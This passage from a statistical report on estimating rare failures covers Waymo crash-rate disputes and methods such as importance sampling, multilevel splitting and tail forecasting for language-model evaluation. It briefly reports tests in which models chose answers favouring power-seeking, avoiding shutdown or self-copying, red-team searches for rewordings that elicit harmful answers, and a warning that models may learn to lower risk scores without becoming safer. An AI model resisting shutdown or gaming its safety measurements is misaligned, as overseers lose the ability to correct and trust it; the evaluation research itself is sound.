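The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, adjusted the Waymo crash data instead of the human data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They kept 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

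The count of 64 gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction, if the human rate is exact. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would report, but they would have had to include more than three times as many to erase the difference. Their 81% reduction in injury crashes nearly matches Waymo's figure. In San Francisco, however, they found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with Waymo's figure of 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different events and different years. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but IIHS notes that the sample was small, so this is weak evidence either that the rates are equal or that Waymo's is higher.

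The same study found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but gives no crash rates for them because neither company's mileage was available. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against ranking companies by such counts, since a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

### Disputes over roads, empty cars and deaths

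Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports objections from several researchers, including Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who argues that the comparison is unfair because Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the right comparison is with people on city streets, which makes Waymo look better because San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. Waymo's benchmark already excludes freeways, which answers much of Liu's objection. Late-night driving is riskier, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

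Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injuries. Pedestrian injuries, which don't depend on who is in the car, show a 93% reduction. So empty cars don't seem to explain most of the difference.

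Waymo also changes its software. Koopman wants the count of miles to restart after each major update, while Waymo answers that splitting the miles would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. Both points are valid, and the pooled figure is best read as an average over past versions.

People also disagree about which drivers to compare robotaxis with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because it is meant to measure the effect on existing traffic. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a professional driver would want a comparison with professional drivers. *“Man bites dog” comes for robotaxis* (Andrew Miller, 2026) discusses a New York report arguing that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers. The report relies too heavily on one crash, which supplies a third of its statistical evidence. In that crash, a speeding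 Tesla hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, or about one per 64 million miles. That is too few crashes to show whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's rate was higher than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objects that this compares crash involvements with deaths, and several vehicles can be involved in one death. It calculates that human-driven vehicles are involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles, which is a higher rate than Waymo's.

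Neither comparison supports a conclusion. The exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, or from one fatal crash per 520 million miles to one per 18 million. Waymo agrees that it lacks the miles to assess fatal crashes separately. If its cars halved the human rate of one fatal-crash involvement per 56 million miles, Waymo would need roughly 1.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion.

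## Sampling methods for failures too rare to observe directly

An evaluator of a language model can test where failures are common and then correct the estimate for having tested there, whereas Waymo has to wait for crashes to happen on the road. The weighted test described earlier, which used a predictor to pick out risky prompts, applied this idea to a limited extent. Rare-event sampling extends it to failure rates so low that a random test of practical size would almost certainly contain no failures.

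### The cost of plain sampling

The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the rate itself. For *n* independent outputs with failure rate *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)/*p* ≈ 1/√(*np*).

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 failures, whatever the failure rate. At a rate of 0.0001, that means about 250,000 outputs, and halving the error takes four times as many. System A's twelve failures give a relative standard error of 29%, before allowing for clustering. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating the failure rate of a model with 99.999% ("five-nines") accuracy to a relative standard error of 10% would take ten million trials.

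### Importance sampling

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a case *x* under the distribution of interest, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it is benign. A case can be a prompt, an output or both. The failure rate is

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability of *x* under some other distribution *Q* changes nothing:

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

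The right-hand side is now an average over *Q*. The evaluator can therefore draw *n* cases from *Q*, which statisticians call the proposal, and estimate the failure rate by

p̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*h*(*x*ᵢ), with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as common, that failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can.

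The best possible proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Every weight then equals *p*, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But an evaluator would need to know *p* already to write down this proposal.

A more realistic ideal is a proposal that fails 20% of the time and keeps the different failures in their original proportions. If the true rate is 0.0001, every failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The only uncertainty is how many of the *n* draws fail, so the relative standard error is

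√(0.8/(0.2*n*)) = 2/√*n*.

Reaching 20% takes 100 draws, compared with 250,000 for plain sampling.

### Uneven weights and missed failures

Real proposals distort the mix of failures, so some weights are much larger than others. Let *s* be the proposal's failure rate and *c* the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. The relative standard error is then

√([(1 + *c*²)/*s* − 1]/*n*).

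With *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 3, reaching 20% takes 1,225 draws instead of 100.

The effective sample size measures this loss. Calculated over the failures in the test, it is

(Σ*w*ᵢ)²/Σ*w*ᵢ².

Suppose 100 draws include 20 failures, of which 19 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.01. The estimated rate is 0.000119, but the effective number of failures is only 1.4. Without the failure with a weight of 0.01, the estimate would have been 0.000019.

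A low effective sample size is a useful warning that an estimate may be unreliable, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the formula uses only the failures that turned up. Suppose a system gives dangerous medical advice at a rate of 0.00006 and leaks private data at a rate of 0.00004. Under the proposal, 20% of draws contain dangerous advice, but only one in a million contains a leak. A test of 1,000 draws will contain no leaks 99.9% of the time. It will typically give an estimate near 0.00006, with a 95% interval of about 0.000053 to 0.000067, although the true rate is 0.0001. If the weights for dangerous advice are all equal, the effective sample size will still be as high as possible.

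One test in a thousand contains a leak, which has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 0.04, 400 times too high. The method is unbiased because the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every test gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

Kim and colleagues reduce this danger with defensive sampling, which mixes the original distribution into the proposal. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. This limits how much one heavily weighted failure can distort the estimate, but it does little to find the leaks, since 100 draws from the original distribution have only a 0.4% chance of containing one. A separate random test is more useful for setting an upper limit on the total failure rate. If the system also produced 20,000 benign outputs in a random test, as System C did, the rule of three would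 give an upper limit of 0.00015, including any failures that the proposal misses.

Grader errors can also distort the estimate more than they would in a random test. In the ideal example with a 20% failure rate, benign outputs make up 80% of the proposal's draws but nearly all of the original system's outputs, so their average weight is about 1.25, which is 2,500 times the weight of a real failure. If the grader wrongly flags one typical benign output among 100 draws, the estimate rises by 0.0125, or 125 times the true rate. An evaluator should therefore recheck the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

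### The first tests on language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton applied these methods to language models in a 2024 paper. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), summarizes the paper. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers and gave them random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's most likely next token.

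The experiment used eight input distributions and, for each, 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once each on average.

ARC tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to how strongly it pushes the model towards the target output, and treats each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also account for combinations of tokens, as when the model outputs the target only if the last two input tokens match. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. ARC thinks this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

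Another method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that triggers the event. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations (its internal numerical state) or to its scores for the next token, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the event. One version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand real activations yield a million synthetic ones. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

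Both importance sampling methods outperformed QLD, and QLD outperformed a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because searching for failures can be infeasible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but they could easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

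These experiments were far from practical use. The random strings were unlike real prompts, and a developer worried about a single token could block it with a filter.

### Rare outputs to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model fails on a given prompt. They sample outputs from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

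Each of these probabilities is a product over all the tokens in the output, so small differences compound. If the copy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 1% higher than the original does, the weight is 1/1.01^200, or about 0.14. A copy that fails more often also tends to differ more from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. The team therefore chose the copy closest to the ideal proposal, as estimated on a tenth of the requests, rather than the one that failed most. For every model tested, the chosen copy gave a lower error than the alternatives.

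The researchers checked the method on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 outputs of the copy with a brute-force estimate from 10,000 outputs of the original. Most estimates agreed closely. Overall, importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

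They repeated the comparison on harmless but leading questions, 20 of which could prompt a model to flatter the user and 20 to invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behavior was rarer.

The agreement with brute force is good evidence for probabilities of 0.001 and above, and weaker evidence below that. At a probability of 0.0001, 10,000 brute-force outputs contain one failure on average, so the brute-force estimate has a relative standard error of 100%. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no failures. The remaining requests with very low probabilities were those on which it happened to find one, so its estimates for them were probably too high. The comparison doesn't check the earlier estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4.

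The paper's test of reworded requests provides some further evidence that importance sampling can identify more dangerous wordings. The test used importance sampling to find the riskiest of 25 rewordings of each request, then sampled the unmodified models directly. With 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the riskiest rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 31% and 5%.

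Measuring each prompt's failure probability more precisely, like running each prompt more often, only slightly improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. Knowing the exact probabilities for all 500 of System A's prompts would lower the standard error only from 0.00031 to about 0.00026.

### Searching a family of prompts

Kim and colleagues look for the prompts on which a model fails. They turned school mathematics problems into templates, with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Their reference distribution gives every version the same probability. They have the model answer a problem several times and count a failure if the most common answer is wrong or there is a tie for most common.

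The failures were highly concentrated. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The researchers learn a proposal from such patterns using the cross-entropy method. They fill the blanks at random and record which versions fail. They then make the values that appear in failures more likely, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q* to correct for how they drew it, and repeat the process. After several rounds, they use the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

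In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling. The saving was larger when failures were more concentrated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, it rose from 3.7-fold when the model voted over 4 answers to 16.4-fold when it voted over 16, because voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently. On that template with 16 answers, the Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.0614% of problems compared with 0.0254%), although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

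An evaluator should probably expect less than a 156-fold saving on a new problem. That figure comes from the best combination of settings for one model and one template, chosen from those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate could not make that choice. The team also excluded model-template pairs with too few failures for a reliable estimate.

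The search also needs some failures to start from. If a round finds none, the method leaves the proposal unchanged and samples again. At a failure rate of 0.0001, a first round of 1,000 problems has about a 90% chance of finding none. Because the method adjusts each blank separately, it may also poorly represent failures that depend on a particular combination of values.

### Multilevel splitting

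Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal that already fails often. It starts from ordinary inputs and works towards failure in stages, using a severity score that rises as a response gets closer to failing. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself, *F*ₘ, as the last. Then

P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁).

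A probability of 0.0001 can thus become a product of four probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate.

Eshra and colleagues use this approach in RARETRAP, a method for models that an evaluator can reach only by sending prompts and reading responses. The failures they study are responses that run on for thousands of tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. Both waste computing power, though neither need be harmful in content. One of their runs estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would generate at least 6,000 tokens:

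1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those responses and made random changes to them. If a change brought the response below 492 tokens, they rejected it and counted the previous prompt again. After 900 such steps, they had another set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth of responses had at least 1,022 tokens.
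3. They repeated the process from those 100 prompts, and the cutoff for the longest tenth rose to 2,243 tokens.
4. They repeated it once more. In this last set, 23.3% of responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 evaluations. At high reasoning effort and a limit of 20,000 tokens, the same number of evaluations gave 0.000335. A random test with 3,700 prompts would produce about one failure on average in either case.

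If the 1,000 prompts at each stage were independent, the first estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match that precision. The true error is probably larger, because the prompts at each later stage all descend from 100 survivors and resemble them. Their results are therefore correlated, much like repeated outputs to one prompt.

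The team compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations, two for each type of failure, and ran RARETRAP five times in each. In all four, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

Splitting can stall if many responses have the same score. In one configuration for Qwen3-14B, the first two cutoffs were both 275 tokens, and the paper gives no estimate. The method also depends on near-failures leading to failures. If a model misbehaved only after one secret phrase and responded normally to every similar phrase, the severity score could not guide the search toward that phrase. A grader that labels outputs only as failing or benign provides no intermediate stages.

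The prompts were not typical of real use. RARETRAP builds each one from 40 tokens, using a small "surrogate" model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their probabilities do not estimate how often these failures happen in deployment.

Changing the surrogate model changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, according to the paper, though the largest change in its tables is about 59-fold. In that case, the estimated chance that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would produce at least 20,000 tokens fell from 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary to 0.93% with prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Both estimates may be correct, because they refer to different prompt distributions. Using the same surrogate for every model makes comparisons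 fairer. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

### Estimates of zero and estimates that are too high

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods from ARC's study on the same small models and added a splitting method that works on activations instead of text. This method's severity score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, which is negative until the target becomes the model's top choice. The method doesn't need to find a failing input, but it may reach activations that no real text could produce.

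Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because none of its sampled inputs produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token than QLD's. For both QLD and splitting, estimates varied much less between repeated runs on the same token than errors varied between tokens. An evaluator therefore can't judge either method's accuracy by checking whether repeated runs agree.

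Zeros also make it difficult to score the methods. ARC used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability *q* and an estimate q̂ is

*q*/q̂ − ln(*q*/q̂) − 1.

ARC's post inverts the ratio, but only the form given here is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest best estimate minimizes the expected loss. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, ARC first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which could turn zeros into positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. The adjustment may also partly explain importance sampling's strong results in ARC's study.

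They propose a different loss,

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, integrated from *q* to q̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes estimates that are too low relative to those that are too high. With ε close to zero, an α of 1.5 penalizes tenfold errors equally in both directions, and a higher α penalizes underestimates more. The Itakura–Saito loss is the special case with α = 2 and ε = 0. To compare errors across tokens of different rarity, the researchers also rescale the loss so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

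The choice of α changed the ranking. At α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD beat splitting because that setting penalized QLD's overestimates only lightly.

In safety testing, it makes sense to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, but the Itakura–Saito loss does so to an extreme degree. If an event has a true probability of one in a billion, an estimate of 100% has a loss of about 19.7, roughly the same as an estimate 24 times too low. A developer who acted on the 100% estimate would shut down a system that almost never fails.

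The "true" probabilities in this benchmark are also uncertain because they are estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, giving a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also caution that nobody has tested whether their results hold for models of modern size.

### What access each method needs

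Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, which rules out several of these methods.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over random token strings | Prompts | Gradients from inside the model, and the exact probability of each input | Estimates of zero |
| QLD | Prompts | Activations | Estimates that are too high |
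| Splitting on activations | Prompts | Activations and the model's final layer | Activations that no text produces |
| Modified copy of the model | Outputs to one prompt | Model weights, and token probabilities from both versions | Failures that the copy rarely produces |
| Learned distribution over templates | Prompts | Responses and correct answers | No failures to start from |
| RARETRAP | Prompts | Responses, plus a small open model to build the prompts | Tied severity scores |

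Importance sampling over prompts is also hard to apply to real traffic, because the weights require each prompt's probability under the reference distribution. That probability is easy to calculate for a template or a string of random tokens, but no formula gives it for the prompts users type. An evaluator with a log of real prompts can instead run the weighted test described earlier on that log. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the estimate covers only prompts that users have already sent.

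## Forecasting failures at larger scale from the riskiest prompts

A developer may want to know how dangerous the riskiest prompt will be once a system is in wide use, but a test will rarely have included that prompt. If an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and users later send a million more from the same distribution, each of the 1,001,000 prompts is equally likely to be the riskiest, so the chance that the riskiest one was in the test is about 0.1%.

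The average failure rate is also not enough to predict how often the riskiest prompts will fail. Two of the models fitted earlier give System A the same overall rate of 0.0006 and fit its test results almost equally well, but they predict very different failure rates for the worst prompt in a million. The zero-inflated Poisson model predicts about 4%, the same rate it gives every prompt that can fail, while the beta-binomial model predicts about 35%.

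### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that one prompt's risk is at most *t*, the riskiest of *n* independent prompts is at most *t* with probability *F*(*t*)^*n*. When *n* is large, small errors in the tail of *F* can therefore greatly change this probability. If one prompt in a million exceeds *t*, a million prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. If one in ten million exceeds *t*, the chance is 10%.

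For most familiar distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves, named after Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. The tail index, ξ, determines which one. It also describes how far values rise above a high threshold, since the excess *y* approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. As ξ approaches zero, this becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

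Suppose one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and the evaluator wants the level that one in 100,000 exceeds. That level is 4.6σ above the threshold if ξ is 0 (Gumbel), 18σ above if ξ is 0.5 (Fréchet), and 1.8σ above if ξ is −0.5 (Weibull). In the Weibull case, no prompt can be more than 2σ above the threshold. Every such extrapolation assumes the tail keeps the same form beyond the data. The theory guarantees this only far enough into the tail, and doesn't specify how far that is.

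### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues turn this theory into a forecast in five steps:

1. They estimate the per-prompt failure probability *p* for each evaluation prompt.
2. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.000001, 0.001, 0.1 and 0.9 become scores of −2.6, −1.9, −0.8 and 2.3.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate the share *S* of all prompts that score at least as high as each one. With 1,000 prompts, a standard choice is 1/1,001 for the highest score, 2/1,001 for the next, and so on.
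4. They fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, by least squares.
5. For *n* prompts, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign before *b*.) The forecast probability is e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have a tail index of zero. The researchers expect this by analogy with training. A language model's average loss falls as a power of the amount of training, and drawing more prompts to find the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so the line is a plausible guess that has to be tested.

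System A's data cannot be used here because only six of its 500 prompts have an estimated probability above zero, and a probability of zero has a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing one harmful sentence and calculating its probability directly from the model's token probabilities.

Suppose the fitted line gives the one-in-100 prompt a failure probability of 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 prompt a probability of 0.0001. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the line implies that it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. For a million prompts, −ln *p* is 9.2/1.5³ ≈ 2.7, which gives a failure probability of 6.5%. The table shows how the forecast changes if the score rises 20% more slowly or more quickly beyond the one-in-1,000 prompt.

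| Prompts in deployment | Slope 20% lower | Fitted slope | Slope 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 6.5% | 12% |

The forecast for a million prompts varies about fourfold. The number of prompts needed to find one that fails at least half the time varies much more, from about 210 million with the higher slope to 94 billion with the lower one. A 20% error is also optimistic, because with ten points even the most efficient estimate of the slope has a standard error of about a third.

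### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first forecast misuse. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract information about that substance. They then forecast the three quantities defined earlier: the highest per-prompt probability, the share of prompts above a threshold and the probability of at least one failure.

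A second set of tests measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These tests varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In both sets of tests, the baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Evaluation prompts | Largest deployment set | Average error of the line | Average error of the baseline |
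|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability | 100 to 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | About 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: at least one failure | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: highest probability | 100 to 1,000 | 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share above one half | 100 to 1,000 | About 100,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

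The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The line had smaller errors than the bell curve in every row, most clearly for the share of prompts above a threshold. For the highest misuse probability, however, the average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. In that test, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues emphasize a more favorable case, with 900 evaluation prompts and 90,000 in deployment, where 86% of misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

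The error for misaligned answers was much lower, at 0.06, partly because many of these probabilities were already high in the evaluation. When no evaluation prompt had a probability above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of failure, because a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. The team therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counting those that contained a key term. The forecast's average error was 0.17 for up to 10,000 prompts, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the evaluation. When the true maximum exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the evaluation, the forecast also exceeded 50% in 75% of cases.

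The forecasts were less useful for deciding whether a red team should spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, their accuracy rose to 79%.

The researchers tested extrapolation over at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require six. They still expect the method to work for billions of prompts, because they think this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale.

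### What ten points cannot determine

The forecast depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the evaluation. For 10,000 deployment prompts, the average error in the highest misuse probability fell from 2.15 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. Averaging forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error for the share of prompts above a threshold, but a developer with a single evaluation set cannot do this.

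The assumption that the tail index is zero is even harder to check. With *k* values above the threshold, an estimate of the index ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*k*. Zhou (2026) uses this classical result to plan sample sizes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. With ten values and a true index of zero, the standard error is about 0.32, so an evaluator could not rule out an index of 0.3 or −0.3. In the example above, an index of 0.3 would raise the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 86%, while an index of −0.3 would lower it to 0.4%.

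Zhou's experiments show that small samples can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of them above the threshold, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97. A standard goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in tail index between two models takes about 1,570 values above the threshold for each model.

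The scale of the scores also mattered. On the raw toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, four language models seemed to have very heavy tails, with tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2. Converting the scores to log-odds and raising the threshold brought the indices to between −0.18 and zero. This is close to what Jones and colleagues assume, but it only weakly supports their method, because Zhou measured the toxicity of one output per prompt rather than each prompt's probability of failure. With a second kind of score, the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit at all.

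### Later tests on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report the most direct test of the method so far in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones.

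That is a harsh test, because 44 prompts are fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the factors come from the worst deployment size for each model. The direction of the error is still worrying, because a forecast that is too high is the safer mistake. Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain both results. Part of the error is an upward bias in the forecast from step 3. Step 3 treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average closer to one in 1,800. The scores therefore seem to climb faster than they do, and the line is usually too steep. A different choice of shares in step 3 can remove this bias, but not the random scatter.

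The rest of the error depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if the scores approach an upper limit, because the line continues past that limit, and too low if the scores accelerate. An evaluator may not know which to expect, even for a familiar kind of prompt. In a related test on flagged WildChat prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when made from 1,000 evaluation prompts, but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000.

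### Kinds of failure that the evaluation missed

The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a dangerous kind of prompt that the evaluation lacked. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the system fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts will contain no such prompt 90% of the time, while a million deployment prompts will contain about 100. In the earlier example, the evaluator would forecast a maximum failure probability of 6.5% when the true maximum is at least 50%. Checking whether the ten highest scores lie on a line would not reveal the problem, because those scores all come from ordinary prompts.

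This may be why the method did better on the generated misuse prompts than on WildChat. Jones and colleagues produced all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, whereas real users write about many unrelated things.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can solve this problem, so they instead fine-tune the model to minimize the forecast's error. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempt ruined the models' ordinary replies, but a gentler version reduced the squared error about threefold. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

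### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen prompts directly from measured probabilities, which they obtain by importance sampling. The average over a random sample of prompts already estimates the average over unseen ones. For the worst case, they calculate the probability that at least one of *n* new prompts has a failure probability above τ:

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*,

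where *F*(τ) is the share of evaluated prompts at or below τ.

They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% (the evaluation set) to predict the worst case among the other 70% (the deployment set). The predictions closely matched the results, but the test was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The prompts also weren't independent, since each request had 25 rewordings. The chance that all 25 would land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so almost every prompt there had another version of the same request in the evaluation set.

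The formula also cannot forecast probabilities higher than the highest one measured in the evaluation. For a threshold just below that maximum, it gives a 90% chance that at least one of the roughly 5,400 deployment prompts will exceed it. For a threshold just above the maximum, the forecast drops to zero, although at least one of the 5,400 would exceed it about 70% of the time if the prompts were drawn independently. A forecast for far more prompts than the evaluator has tested therefore still needs an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line. Using the measured probabilities could make that line more relevant, because they are based on a judgment of the whole answer instead of on fixed sentences.

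Related prompts can also make the fitted line less reliable. If the ten riskiest prompts are all versions of two requests, they provide little more information than two points would. An evaluator can test for this by keeping similar prompts on the same side of the split and checking whether the forecast is still accurate.

### Users who adapt

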